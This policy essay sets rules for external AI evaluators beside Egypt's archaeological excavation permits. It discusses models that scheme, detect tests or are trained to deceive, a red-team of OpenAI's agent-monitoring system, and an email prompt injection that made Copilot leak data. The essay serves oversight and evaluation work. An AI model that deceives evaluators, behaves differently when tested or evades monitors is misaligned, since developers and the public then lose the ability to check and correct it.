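Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model shortly before its release, when training was complete. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the fullest case that this is too late. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before its public release, that many risks depend as much on the developer's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that some models can detect when they are being tested.

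The third problem is particularly difficult because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that evaluators need white-box access. The first and second problems are easier to demonstrate. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so examining a finished product could not have prevented it.

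Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more specific argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model would escape detection only if it timed its misbehaviour so that none was visible under effective oversight, and if its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. A model might acquire these properties gradually, in which case a checkpoint (a version saved during training) could show what the final version hides. Assessors who see only the final version have a problem similar to that of an archaeologist studying a museum object with no record of the layer it came from.

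Apollo proposes three kinds of access to the training process:

- **Checkpoint evaluations** test the saved versions without revealing the training data. The developer can run the evaluator's tests itself. Direct access is more useful, since the evaluator can then follow up a surprising answer.
- **Data inspections** cover what went into the training: example answers, the tasks set for the model, its attempts at them and the rewards it received.
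- **Process reviews** examine the developer's own decisions, such as what it changed after noticing bad behaviour. If a developer keeps training on more acceptable-looking reasoning whenever it sees something alarming, it may teach the model to hide its reasoning.

Data inspections are the hardest for a company to accept. Apollo separates information that is valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit in a sentence or two. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. Measures like these can't protect a short secret once an evaluator has learned it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or with the small part of a run in which the model's behaviour changed sharply.

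Apollo admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and in July it said that nobody had yet seen a schemer emerge in the wild. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But internal use and weak procedures are reason enough for earlier access, even without the theory of scheming, and the Hugging Face attack is an example of both. Earlier assessment can also run alongside training, so it need not delay a release.

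### Matching access to a question

Access alone does not produce evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) pointed out soon after the September pledges. GovAI describes two earlier visits that illustrate this. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being on site clearly did not make up for lacking the right records, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because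 an incident is harder to reconstruct than a monitoring system is to probe.

One way to decide which records matter is to start from what the company says about its own safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should set out to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the company lists four claims that any developer should be able to make about subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

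- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The team that Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI will examine the same four subjects.

A claim of this kind can turn out to be false, and it makes clear what evidence would settle it. But a company may claim only what it can easily prove. Apollo's fixed list reduces that risk because every developer has to answer the same points, though evaluators could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to list. The Egyptian permit handles this well, since it specifies where a mission may dig and lets it record whatever it finds there. An AI permit could likewise name the claim, list the training runs and records that the evaluator may examine,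 and let the evaluator pursue anything unexpected within them. For material outside those limits, GovAI recommends that the company agree to each request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it give the evaluator that reason.

If an evaluator wants to know whether a company's latest reinforcement learning run rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers, they can find the least access needed to answer that question by trying more limited forms of access first.

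1. **Queries to the finished model.** These might reveal deception, but they can't show whether training rewarded it. If the model behaves well, it may simply have recognised the test.
2. **Queries to saved versions, with their raw reasoning.** The evaluator can now see when deceptive behaviour appeared or disappeared. This evidence still comes from the evaluator's own tests, and the question is about the tasks on which the company trained the model.
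3. **The model's attempts at those tasks, with the rewards.** The evaluator picks two saved versions between which the behaviour changed and reads the records from that part of the run. If deceptive attempts received high rewards, the answer is yes. The evaluator also needs a short briefing on how the rewards worked, because a company may discard bad attempts instead of marking them down.

The permit can be limited to this access because the evaluator doesn't need to copy the weights or change the model, so the company avoids the riskiest row of the matrix. It still takes on the risks of sharing training data, mainly accidental exposure and the chance that someone learns how to build a similar model. Having the evaluator read the records on the company's own machines reduces the risk of a leak, and a confidentiality agreement has to cover the briefing.

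The evaluator must choose which part of the run to read, because the company could otherwise offer a harmless one. A clean result for one part does not show that the rest is clean, so a company that wants to say the whole run was clean has to allow random samples from all of it. The agreement can also adapt Egypt's minimum-work clause by specifying how many records the evaluator will read. Without such a figure, a company could get credit for admitting evaluators who had barely started. A deposit is less suitable, because even a sum large enough to bankrupt a small non-profit evaluator would not compensate a company for stolen weights.

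### Researchers without an institution

A rule that admits only members of recognised institutions will exclude some capable people. Hurel and colleagues describe how researchers at Aim Security Labs found in early 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data. A list of approved AI evaluators might easily have omitted them. Independent researchers are also less likely to depend on a company for their next contract, so excluding them shuts out some of the people most willing to report bad news to the company. Affiliation is also weak evidence of independence. METR, for example, has social ties to AI companies.

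The usual reply is that a company can admit different people at different levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Anyone who passed an identity check and agreed to report dangerous findings responsibly could get query access, which has one of the lowest overall risks in the matrix. Applicants would need to show much stronger evidence of skill and trustworthiness to get access to training records and model internals.

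This answers only part of the objection. If the upper tiers still depended on affiliation, independent researchers could test finished models but not see the evidence about training and internal use that Apollo considers most important. The upper tiers should therefore depend on things an individual can acquire, such as a record of good work and responsible disclosure. Companies reasonably worry that a person working alone will have poor computer security, but this matters much less if the work takes place on the company's own machines.

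Accountability is harder to replace, because a company or regulator can't do much to an individual who breaks the rules and disappears. Egypt requires graduate students to work through an advisor. Similarly, an established evaluator could sponsor an independent researcher for one part of an assessment and take responsibility for that person's conduct. Brundage and colleagues propose subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. Some good researchers won't find or want a sponsor. Excluding them from training records is probably an acceptable loss, since nobody can reverse a leak, but the lack of a sponsor would be a poor reason to refuse them query access.

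## Supervision, violations and sanctions

Once a season starts, the SCA relies on an inspector to report whether the mission is following its permit. The 2010 regulations require at least one of these inspectors, called "accompanying archaeologists," at every site, all day, for as long as the mission works. The SCA chooses the inspector and prefers people who have trained at its field schools.

### What an Egyptian inspector does

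At the start of the season, the inspector writes a report describing the site and the limits of the licence, and the head of the mission signs it. Movable finds must reach a storeroom on the day they are excavated. The storeroom opens and closes only in the inspector's presence, under both the inspector's seal and the mission's, and the director of the local antiquities area keeps the key. A mission that carries out geophysical surveys or anthropological work must also bring a member of the SCA's research centre, presumably because an ordinary inspector could not judge the results.

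Every month the inspector reports to the area director on the mission's progress and its compliance with the rules. The head of the mission must sign the report on the boundaries but not the monthly one, so the mission has no formal chance to soften it.

An inspector who spends a season with a team has reasons to be lenient with it, and in 2002 the Supreme Council of Antiquities (SCA) tried to limit those reasons. It rotated inspectors every season, and no mission could ask to keep one. The mission paid the SCA 1,000 Egyptian pounds a month for an inspector who lived with the expedition, or 1,500 for one who lived elsewhere and had to travel. Inspectors could not accept cash rewards or any other money, and a mission with a complaint about an inspector had to take it to the SCA's Secretary General. The 2010 regulations keep the rotation and let the SCA's board set the rate. Rotation has two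 drawbacks: every new inspector has to learn the site from the beginning, and a mission that dislikes a strict inspector can wait a year for a different one.

An inspector can be present at a dig without supervising it. Hawass wrote that before his reforms, inspectors waited in expedition houses drinking tea. He was praising his own record, but the complaint is plausible, because an official who has never dug can't tell whether a team is digging a trench well. The preference for field-school training is a response to that problem.

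Inspectors with a permanent grade are also judicial officers under Article 48 of the People's Assembly's law, so they can officially record offences against the antiquities law. Anyone who deliberately damages an antiquity faces three to seven years in prison, but SCA employees, including inspectors, and members of missions face a harsher form of imprisonment and a larger fine.

### The permit of 1924

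Much of this system goes back to a permit that the Antiquities Service sent to excavators in July 1924. *The Foreign Interference in Governing the Archaeological Work in Egypt* (Elkashef and Zaki, 2022) reconstructs its terms from British diplomatic files. Pierre Lacau, the head of the Service, attributed new conditions on staff, visits and surveillance to two years of difficulties with one excavator. He almost certainly meant Howard Carter, who had found Tutankhamun's tomb in November 1922. In February 1924 Carter stopped work after the government refused to let his colleagues' wives visit the tomb, and the Service locked him out.

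Article 3 of the permit required the Service's written consent to any change of director and its approval of changes to the research staff. Under Article 4, only the excavators and the Service's agents could enter the site, though the Service could issue permits to visitors or turn them all away. Article 5 gave the Service an "absolute right of surveillance and control", through its agents, over the care of the finds and the scientific conduct of the dig. If an excavator broke any condition, the head of the Service or any agent he had authorised could suspend the work.

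Some foreign archaeologists complained that this gave the Service "practically despotic powers over almost every detail of their work". Flinders Petrie, one of the best-known British excavators, moved to Palestine in 1926. Another British archaeologist, Cecil Firth, pointed out that James Henry Breasted, a leading American critic of the Service, had an expedition in Palestine that accepted stricter conditions than Egypt's without protest. This was a good reply to the claim that surveillance made excavation impossible. It also suggests that the excavators cared more about their share of the finds, which the same permit left to the Service's discretion.

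The critics had a stronger case on Article 5, because an official who supervises the "scientific conduct" of a dig can interfere with its methods as well as prevent theft. The present regulations still give the SCA full authority over missions' methods. An AI company with that authority over its evaluators would decide how they tested its systems.

### Two kinds of inspection at an AI company

In Egypt the state inspects the mission and not the reverse, whereas an AI company and its evaluators have to inspect each other. The evaluators examine the company, and the company watches them because one of them could steal or leak something. An embedded evaluator is therefore in the position of both the mission and the inspector. Egypt's rules for missions, such as the sealed storeroom, suit the evaluator's role as a visitor, and its rules for keeping inspectors honest suit the evaluator's role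 as an examiner.

Hurel and colleagues list controls that a company can use to supervise evaluators. The first two columns below summarise some of them. The third column gives an inference about how each control could affect an evaluation.

| Control | What it guards against | How it could weaken the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs and reviews of query patterns | Theft of the model, or gradual reconstruction of its abilities | The company learns what the evaluators suspect before they report it |
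| Secure environments that allow no exports | Theft and accidental leaks | Evaluators can't keep evidence or analyse it with their own tools |
| Access on a need-to-know basis | Learning how to build a similar model | The company decides what the evaluators need to know |
| Monitoring for unusual activity | Stolen passwords | An evaluator who follows an unexpected lead looks like an intruder |
| Credentials that expire automatically | Access that continues after permission ends | The company can answer slowly until time runs out |

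Hurel and colleagues also assign responsibility for all the technical controls to the developer, and for nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to the developer and the evaluator jointly. They assign none to an outside body. That is reasonable for preventing theft, but it leaves the developer in charge of the records of its own examination.

Suppose an evaluator searches a training run for signs that the model was deceiving its graders. If the company's managers read the logs of that search, they will know which run is under suspicion. They might find and fix the fault before the evaluator reports. That would be good for safety, but readers of the report might never learn how long the fault had existed. The managers could also work out which employee had suggested looking there. There is no public evidence that a company has used its logs in this way, but an evaluator who thinks it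 possible may search less freely.

The company should keep logs, since nobody can take back stolen weights, but it should restrict who reads them. Software can alert the security team to a large file transfer without showing anyone what the evaluator was asking. The company could keep the full logs under two keys, one of them held by the evaluator or a third party, as the Egyptian storeroom has two seals. If the company suspected theft, both sides would open the logs together.

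Rotation, fixed pay and reports to a third party all carry over from the Egyptian inspector to the AI evaluator, with some changes. Replacing a whole team every season would lose too much knowledge, because evaluators need weeks to learn a company's code and records. American accounting rules are a better model, since they require the lead partner on an audit to change every five years but let the firm stay. AI companies change faster than most audited businesses, so an evaluation organization could replace half its team each year. The rule that no mission may request its inspector matters more than the exact interval. An AI company should be able to reject a named person on security grounds, with reasons, but not choose its evaluators.

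Fixed pay for inspectors works in Egypt because the mission pays the SCA, at a rate that neither the mission nor the inspector sets. The ban on other payments is easy to copy. During an assessment, AI evaluators should not accept consulting work, shares or job offers from the company they are examining.

The Egyptian inspector also reports to someone outside the mission. This is harder to arrange at an AI company, which is usually the first to read the report unless a regulator or an independent committee is involved.

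### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

One of the deepest reviews so far had this limitation. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee tested the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, they had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to the monitor's prompts and configuration. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They produced a 61-page report for OpenAI's research and security staff, and METR published its own account in October.

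These terms were much better than those for that summer's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had planned only two days at OpenAI, which invited them back twice because the first data were not enough. Within a few weeks, the same company gave evaluators from the same two organisations very different access, which shows how much the terms depend on what the host wants examined.

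The review of the monitoring system led to changes. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed every vulnerability METR had found that affected OpenAI's production safeguards, but METR had not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI was already expanding the system when the review began, so it might have made some of the changes anyway.

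Sending the full report to the people who could fix the problems was sensible, because an early public account might have helped someone exploit them. Sending a copy to a regulator or an independent committee at the same time would still have avoided that risk, and would have created an outside record of what the company knew and when. The agreement should also let the evaluators return to test the repairs. Egypt's 2002 rules included a similar provision, which barred a mission from returning to its site until it had conserved the previous season's finds.

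### Suspension, termination and bans in Egypt

The mildest formal sanction is suspension. Under the 2002 rules, the SCA would suspend a mission that failed to notify it formally of a new discovery. The 2010 regulations let the Permanent Committee suspend work temporarily or permanently for any violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

Termination is less flexible, at least on paper. Article 140 of the regulations requires the SCA to end a licence if any member of the mission breaks any condition, if the mission transfers the licence or made a false statement in its application, or if a court convicts a member of an antiquities crime. On a literal reading, a university could lose its site because one student came back after hours to look for a lost notebook. The committee has to approve each termination, so it can presumably treat a small breach under the milder rule. But a mission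 can't know which rule the committee will choose, and selective enforcement of a strict rule gives officials a great deal of power over people they dislike.

The heaviest sanction against an institution is the ban under Article 37 of the People's Assembly's law, which lasts at least five years and has no maximum. One member's crime is enough to trigger it, which is harsh on colleagues who did nothing wrong but gives every institution a strong reason to watch its own people. Egypt used exclusion long before this law, refusing German institutions permits until 1929 in the dispute over the bust of Nefertiti.

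In June 2003 a University of York team led by the Egyptologist Joann Fletcher announced that a mummy in the Valley of the Kings might be Nefertiti. The Discovery Channel had paid for the expedition and was making a film about it. According to Hawass, the news spread worldwide before the SCA knew about it, and the Permanent Committee stopped Fletcher from working in Egypt because she had broken the rules.

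Hawass was also unfair to claim that Fletcher gave no evidence, because the team pointed to the mummy's shaven head and double-pierced ear, and to a wig found nearby. The evidence was weak, though, and genetic tests published in 2010 identified the woman as Tutankhamun's mother and a daughter of Amenhotep III, which most Egyptologists think rules out Nefertiti. But mistaken identifications are ordinary in archaeology, and other specialists can correct them. The offence was announcing this one without going through the SCA. An AI company should sanction evaluators only for breaches of security or confidentiality, never for their conclusions.

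In October 2009 the SCA broke off cooperation with the Louvre over painted fragments from the tomb of Tetiky, an Eighteenth Dynasty official, at Luxor. The museum had bought them in 2000 and 2003 and said it had acted in good faith. Under the 2002 rules, Egypt would not cooperate with any museum that bought stolen artefacts. The break halted the Louvre's excavation at Saqqara, although the dispute did not concern its fieldwork. France agreed within days to return the fragments, and President Sarkozy handed one of them to President Mubarak that December.

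This sanction worked quickly because the Louvre wanted to dig at Saqqara and only Egypt could allow it. It also stopped the work of archaeologists who had not bought anything. A single AI evaluator has no such leverage, because a company can usually find another, but evaluators could gain some by acting together. If a company expelled one of them for an unwelcome finding and the others refused to replace it, the company would struggle to keep its public promises of outside assessment. Such refusals would have to be rare and well justified, because they would also leave the company's models with fewer outside checks.

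### Loss of access and safe harbours

An AI company can punish a violation within minutes by cutting off access. It can also sue for breach of contract, or decline to invite the evaluator again without giving a reason. The threat is probably worse for independent researchers. They often have only an ordinary customer account, which they can lose for breaking the terms of use, and testing whether a model will help make a weapon looks much like trying to make one.

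In 2024 Shayne Longpre and more than twenty co-authors proposed a safe harbour for researchers working in good faith. AI companies would make a legal commitment not to sue them and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts. The technical commitment is harder to keep, because a company can't immediately tell who is acting in good faith. The proposal would address this by letting trusted outside bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or by giving suspended researchers an independent appeal.

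Hurel and colleagues include among their contractual controls safe-harbour clauses and a duty on evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. Together, these let the developer hear quickly about a serious danger and let evaluators report it without fearing a lawsuit. A safe harbour still has to exclude some conduct, such as copying weights or publishing a working attack before the developer has had a reasonable time to fix the weakness. It should also define good faith in advance, or the developer will decide what it means after reading the results.

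Egypt's law has no safe harbour for research, but Article 45 bis exempts people from the penalties for smuggling and theft if they report their own crime before an investigation begins. An AI agreement could similarly promise that evaluators will not lose access if they promptly report an honest mistake, such as saving a transcript to the wrong laptop. Without that promise, evaluators have a reason to hide small leaks.

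### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A company can also punish its own employees for what they tell an evaluator. At the start of October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

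OpenAI has not publicly named METR as that organisation. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct without giving details, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. It later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

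Korbak, who was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI had told him in conversation, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. All three replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had done his best to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. They wrote that he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

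Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the three researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and a concern for safety does not excuse every disclosure. The main disagreement is over the rules. OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies, while the researchers say the policies were still being developed. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies that applied at the time, with any secrets removed.

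Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. The November agreements restrict which employees some evaluators may talk to, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason. The effect on other employees may matter more. Someone who has read that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building may say less to the next evaluator, even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing him.

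Safe harbours for researchers don't protect these employees. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who told METR the same thing would apparently not be covered. Article 136 of the Egyptian regulations suggests a remedy, because it obliges a mission to give the SCA's officials whatever documents and information they need for their work. If an AI company accepted a similar duty towards its evaluators, an employee who answered a question within the agreed scope would be carrying out the company's obligation, and the company could not easily treat the answer as misconduct. The agreement would have to list the subjects that employees may discuss.

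### Who hears an appeal

Neither system provides good independent review of sanctions. In Egypt, the Permanent Committee decides on suspensions and must approve terminations under the regulations, while the SCA's board can end permits under Article 37. Both bodies belong to the SCA, which also employs the inspector who reported the violation. The committee's outside specialists provide some independence, but the regulations give a mission no right to a hearing or an appeal. Article 25 of the law lets people appeal to the minister within sixty days, but only over the amount of compensation for property.

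A mission could go to court as a last resort, since Egypt's 2014 constitution forbids exempting any administrative decision from judicial review. But this is unlikely to help much, because the mission could win its case years later and still need the SCA's approval for the next season. Carter sued the government in 1924, but he got back into Tutankhamun's tomb the following year by negotiating a new permit.

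Appeals at AI companies also tend to stay inside the company, as Transluce's route to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does. The three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to that committee and two other OpenAI bodies responsible for safety, but it was not an appeal, and nobody was obliged to rule on it. They also mentioned a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo, which they said nobody had put to them. Whether or not that is true, a fair procedure has to begin by telling people in writing what they are accused of.

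An access agreement could do better by separating emergency action from final decisions. The company should be able to suspend an evaluator at once if it suspects theft, because the weights could be stolen while it waited for a committee. It would then have two working days, say, to give written reasons, and an outside panel would have ten more to decide whether the evaluator may return. If the company missed its deadline, the suspension would lapse. During the suspension, the company would have to preserve the logs and the model versions under study, so that it could not use a suspension to get rid of evidence.

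Where a regulator exists, it could run the panel. Elsewhere, an accrediting body could appoint a security specialist and an experienced evaluator who had no stake in the case. Companies would reasonably object that the panel adds people who might leak information. To limit that risk, the panel could meet on the company's premises and see only the records in dispute. If it was still unsure after ten days, it could restore the evaluator's query access while it finished considering the rest.

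## How Egypt divided finds and what replaced the division

For about a century, excavators in Egypt usually took home part of what they dug up. Museums and private patrons paid for much of the work because they hoped to receive objects, so any change in the excavators' share threatened the next season's funding. A dispute over that share in the 1920s drew in the British, American and French governments. Egypt now keeps all finds and instead offers missions the right to study and publish them.

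### Exports despite a ban

Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, banned antiquities exports in August 1835. Later laws gave the state whatever excavators unearthed, and in May 1880 Khedive Tawfik, one of his successors, declared all monuments and antiquities public property, according to Elkashef and Zaki.

The Egypt Exploration Fund, a British society that paid for excavations with its members' subscriptions, accepted these terms when it started in 1882. It warned in a notice in The Times that "no antiquities can be removed from the country", according to *Scattered Finds* (Stevenson, 2019), a history of the objects that British excavators sent abroad. After the Fund's first season, everything went to Cairo except two granite sculptures, which the Khedive gave to England.

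The ban weakened after November 1883, when Flinders Petrie, who was about to dig for the Fund, visited Gaston Maspero, the French head of the Antiquities Service, in Paris. Under an agreement signed in January, everything Petrie's team dug up belonged to the Egyptian government. The museum also had first choice of the objects he bought at his sites, but it had to pay for what it took. In June Petrie also asked to export some objects "of no particular value, but worth taking to England". Maspero agreed, and sixteen crates left Egypt that autumn.

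*Reuniting archives and artefacts*, by the Egypt Exploration Society, the Fund's successor, describes such exports as duplicates and pieces the Service did not consider nationally important. Stevenson points out that whether an object counted as a duplicate depended on who had the authority to decide. A pot could be surplus to the Cairo museum, which had plenty like it, and still be the best evidence for the date of the grave it came from.

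By about 1910 Maspero's settled practice was to keep the unique objects for the Cairo Museum and give excavators the rest, in return for the large sums they had spent. This suited both sides, but no law entitled the excavators to anything, and a less generous successor could have ended the practice.

### The law of 1912

Law No. 14 of June 1912 turned the favour into a right. Article 12 required a licence for any search for antiquities, even on the searcher's own land, and promised the licence holder a share under Article 11. Elkashef and Zaki quote that share as "one-half of the objects so discovered or of their value". According to ahmedazimelgamel's rough translation, *antiquities law no 14 of 1912 12 june* (2022), Article 11 also provided for a choice between lots and let each side put its own value on objects that the Service took.

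The fixed half did not suit the museum particularly well. Reginald Engelbach, a keeper there, complained that equal shares loaded it with pottery and other unimportant objects that it had no proper place to store or exhibit. For some years the Service seems to have been lenient with excavators because it was short of staff. From 1920 it took the important objects, up to about half the total value, and left the small ones to the excavator. Within eight years of the law, the Service had mostly returned to Maspero's method, but with a limit on how much it could take.

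### How the bust of Nefertiti reached Berlin

The most famous division took place a few months after the law. The German Egyptologist Ludwig Borchardt was digging for the German Oriental Society at Tell el-Amarna, once the capital of the pharaoh Akhenaten. James Simon, a Berlin businessman, paid for the work. Egypt had agreed from the beginning to divide the finds equally in exchange for this funding, according to the Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation's *The History of the Finds* (2023). In 1912 the team found a painted bust of Akhenaten's wife, Nefertiti.

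The foundation runs the Berlin museums that now hold the bust. The Prussian Cultural Heritage Foundation's *First exhibition of the bust of Nefertiti 100 years ago* (2024) describes the division roughly as follows:

1. The excavators set out the finds in open boxes, with photographs of the outstanding pieces, including the bust.
2. In January 1913 Gustave Lefebvre, the Antiquities Service inspector responsible for the excavation, came to examine them.
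3. Lefebvre chose one half for the Egyptian government.
4. The other half went to Berlin and became Simon's property, because he alone had financed the excavation.

Simon kept the bust in his villa at first, then gave it to the Berlin museums in 1920 with the rest of his share.

A secretary of the German Oriental Society who attended the meeting on 20 January gave a less favourable account of it in a 1924 document, which *Der Spiegel* publicised in 2009. DW's *Nefertiti Bust* reports that he wrote that Borchardt "wanted to save the bust for us". The bust lay tightly wrapped at the bottom of a box in a poorly lit room. Borchardt showed Lefebvre an unflattering photograph and told him the bust was made of gypsum, a cheap material. That was at best half true, since the bust has a limestone core under its painted plaster.

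The foundation told DW that the division was perfectly legal and that the photographs clearly showed the objects' beauty and quality. Smithsonian Magazine's *German Archaeologists Discovered the Iconic Bust of Nefertiti* notes that people have long disputed the legality and ethics of the transaction. The secretary wrote eleven years after the event, but he belonged to the side that gained from the division and had no obvious reason to falsely accuse his own colleagues of a trick. Borchardt probably did play down the bust, but Lefebvre could have unwrapped it, and he chose his half under a procedure both sides had accepted.

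Pierre Lacau, also French, was running the Antiquities Service by the time Berlin put the bust on display, and he seems to have taken much the same view. He called the export a mistake by Lefebvre and asked for the bust back on moral rather than legal grounds. According to Elkashef and Zaki, Egypt offered two statues from the Cairo Museum in exchange after King Fuad visited Berlin in May 1929. The Prussian culture minister approved, and Lacau and the director of the Berlin museum reached an agreement in May 1930. Borchardt and the German press opposed it, and the bust stayed in Berlin.

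Even if Borchardt behaved perfectly, the procedure was weak because the official had to choose from what the excavator showed him. The excavator knew the finds far better and gained if the official overlooked something. An AI evaluator who has to choose which records to examine from a company's own summary is in Lefebvre's position. A full index of the records, with dates and sizes, would make it harder for the company to conceal a record.

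### A sarcophagus that could not be halved

In the 1920–21 season, Herbert Winlock of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York excavated at Deir el-Bahari, on the west bank at Luxor. He found the limestone sarcophagus of Aashyt, one of King Mentuhotep II's wives, in the king's temple. It was a unique work of art and the expedition's only find of real value.

Article 11 worked badly for such a find. Suppose a season's finds were worth £1,000, and £900 of that was a single sarcophagus that would be ruined if it were cut in half. Each side was due £500. If the museum kept the sarcophagus, the excavator could take everything else and the museum would still owe him £400. If the excavator took it, he would owe the museum £400 and Egypt would lose the one piece it wanted.

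In the end Egypt kept the sarcophagus and gave the Metropolitan Museum a statue from Luxor Temple. This was a sensible compromise, but Egypt had to give up one antiquity to keep another, and it could not do this for every great find without depleting its own collections. The Service later argued that a true division was impossible when an excavator found one important group that ought to stay together, and that money was inadequate compensation. It was right about the first point. Money might have satisfied a private investor, but not a museum that had promised its donors Egyptian sculpture.

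### The circular of October 1922

In February 1922 Britain ended its protectorate and recognised Egypt as independent, with reservations. Egyptians who read in the newspapers that valuable objects were leaving the country began to ask the Antiquities Service why it had allowed this. On 10 October the Service told excavators in a circular that the government intended to change the law. The equal division would apply for the last time in the 1922–23 season. After that, the Service would give excavators only what it did not need for its own collections.

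About three weeks later Howard Carter found the tomb of Tutankhamun. John Maxwell, the president of the Egypt Exploration Society (formerly the Fund), later blamed the changes on the troubles over that tomb. The dates show that he was wrong about the division, though the discovery did harden Egyptian opinion. Lord Carnarvon, who paid for Carter's work, told the Egyptologist Alan Gardiner that there was enough to fill the British Museum's upstairs Egyptian section. He expected a share, but Egypt kept everything.

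British and American archaeologists met at University College London on 5 December 1922 and sent a formal protest to the Egyptian cabinet, the British High Commissioner and Lacau. Their main argument was about money. Winlock said the new rule would end all excavation in Egypt, because the people who paid for it expected objects in return. His expedition alone spent $25,000 a year, which he said went to villages along the Nile. Other protesters said foreign museums "obviously cannot afford to spend money to enrich the Cairo Museum". American institutions funded seven of the eight foreign expeditions by the early 1920s, so the threat was serious. Diplomatic pressure helped delay the change until the autumn of 1924.

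Gardiner told the British government that the Cairo Museum already received more than it could look after, that its staff was "ludicrously inadequate" and that its registers listed only a third of what it held. He argued that sending antiquities to museums around the world would help to preserve them and teach more people about Egypt. Engelbach's complaint about storage suggests that Gardiner was at least partly right. But his argument supported giving away surplus objects, which Lacau was offering to do. It did not show that excavators had a right to half of everything, including pieces for which Egypt had no equivalent.

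The Service replied that the law of 1912 was more generous to excavators than any other country's. It said Egypt was still willing to give up objects of the highest importance if it already had similar ones, but that "the claim to a half-and-half division is no longer tolerable". Even the Archaeological Joint Committee, a British body led by British Museum director Frederic Kenyon, accepted that national museums have first claim to a full representation of their own antiquities, though it wanted excavators to have an adequate share of what was left.

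### Article 10 of the 1924 permit

Lacau could not get his new law enacted, so he put its main rule into the permit. Elkashef and Zaki quote Article 10, which every excavator had to accept for the season beginning on 1 November 1924. It required excavators to hand over all antiquities to the Service. These would become public property, except for any the Service chose "dans sa discrétion" (at its discretion) to give to the permit holder.

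The excavators had a good legal objection. The 1912 law had not been repealed and still entitled them to half the finds, and the permit imposed terms that Egypt had not yet written into law. In practice the objection helped them very little, because they needed a new contract every year and could not dig without signing it.

The Metropolitan Museum did refuse, suspending its work at Lisht and Deir el-Bahari in November 1924. Albert Lythgoe, its senior Egyptologist, said that between 300 and 400 Egyptian workmen had lost their jobs. The museum had more money than most and could afford to wait, but its decision harmed the workmen most, and they had no say in the dispute.

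Lacau tried to bring the museum back. In a letter of 1 April 1925, he wrote that the government wanted to form complete and logical series of antiquities representing the whole of Egyptian civilisation. Once it had what it needed, excavators would receive everything else. The museum's trustees found the letter's content acceptable, but in June they decided to resume work only if the Egyptian government confirmed it in a permanent and official form.

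### Why a letter was not enough

A letter from Lacau committed only him, and he might change his mind or lose his post. Several excavators did not trust him anyway. Excavators also had to raise money before a season began, and donors would want to know what they could expect at the end.

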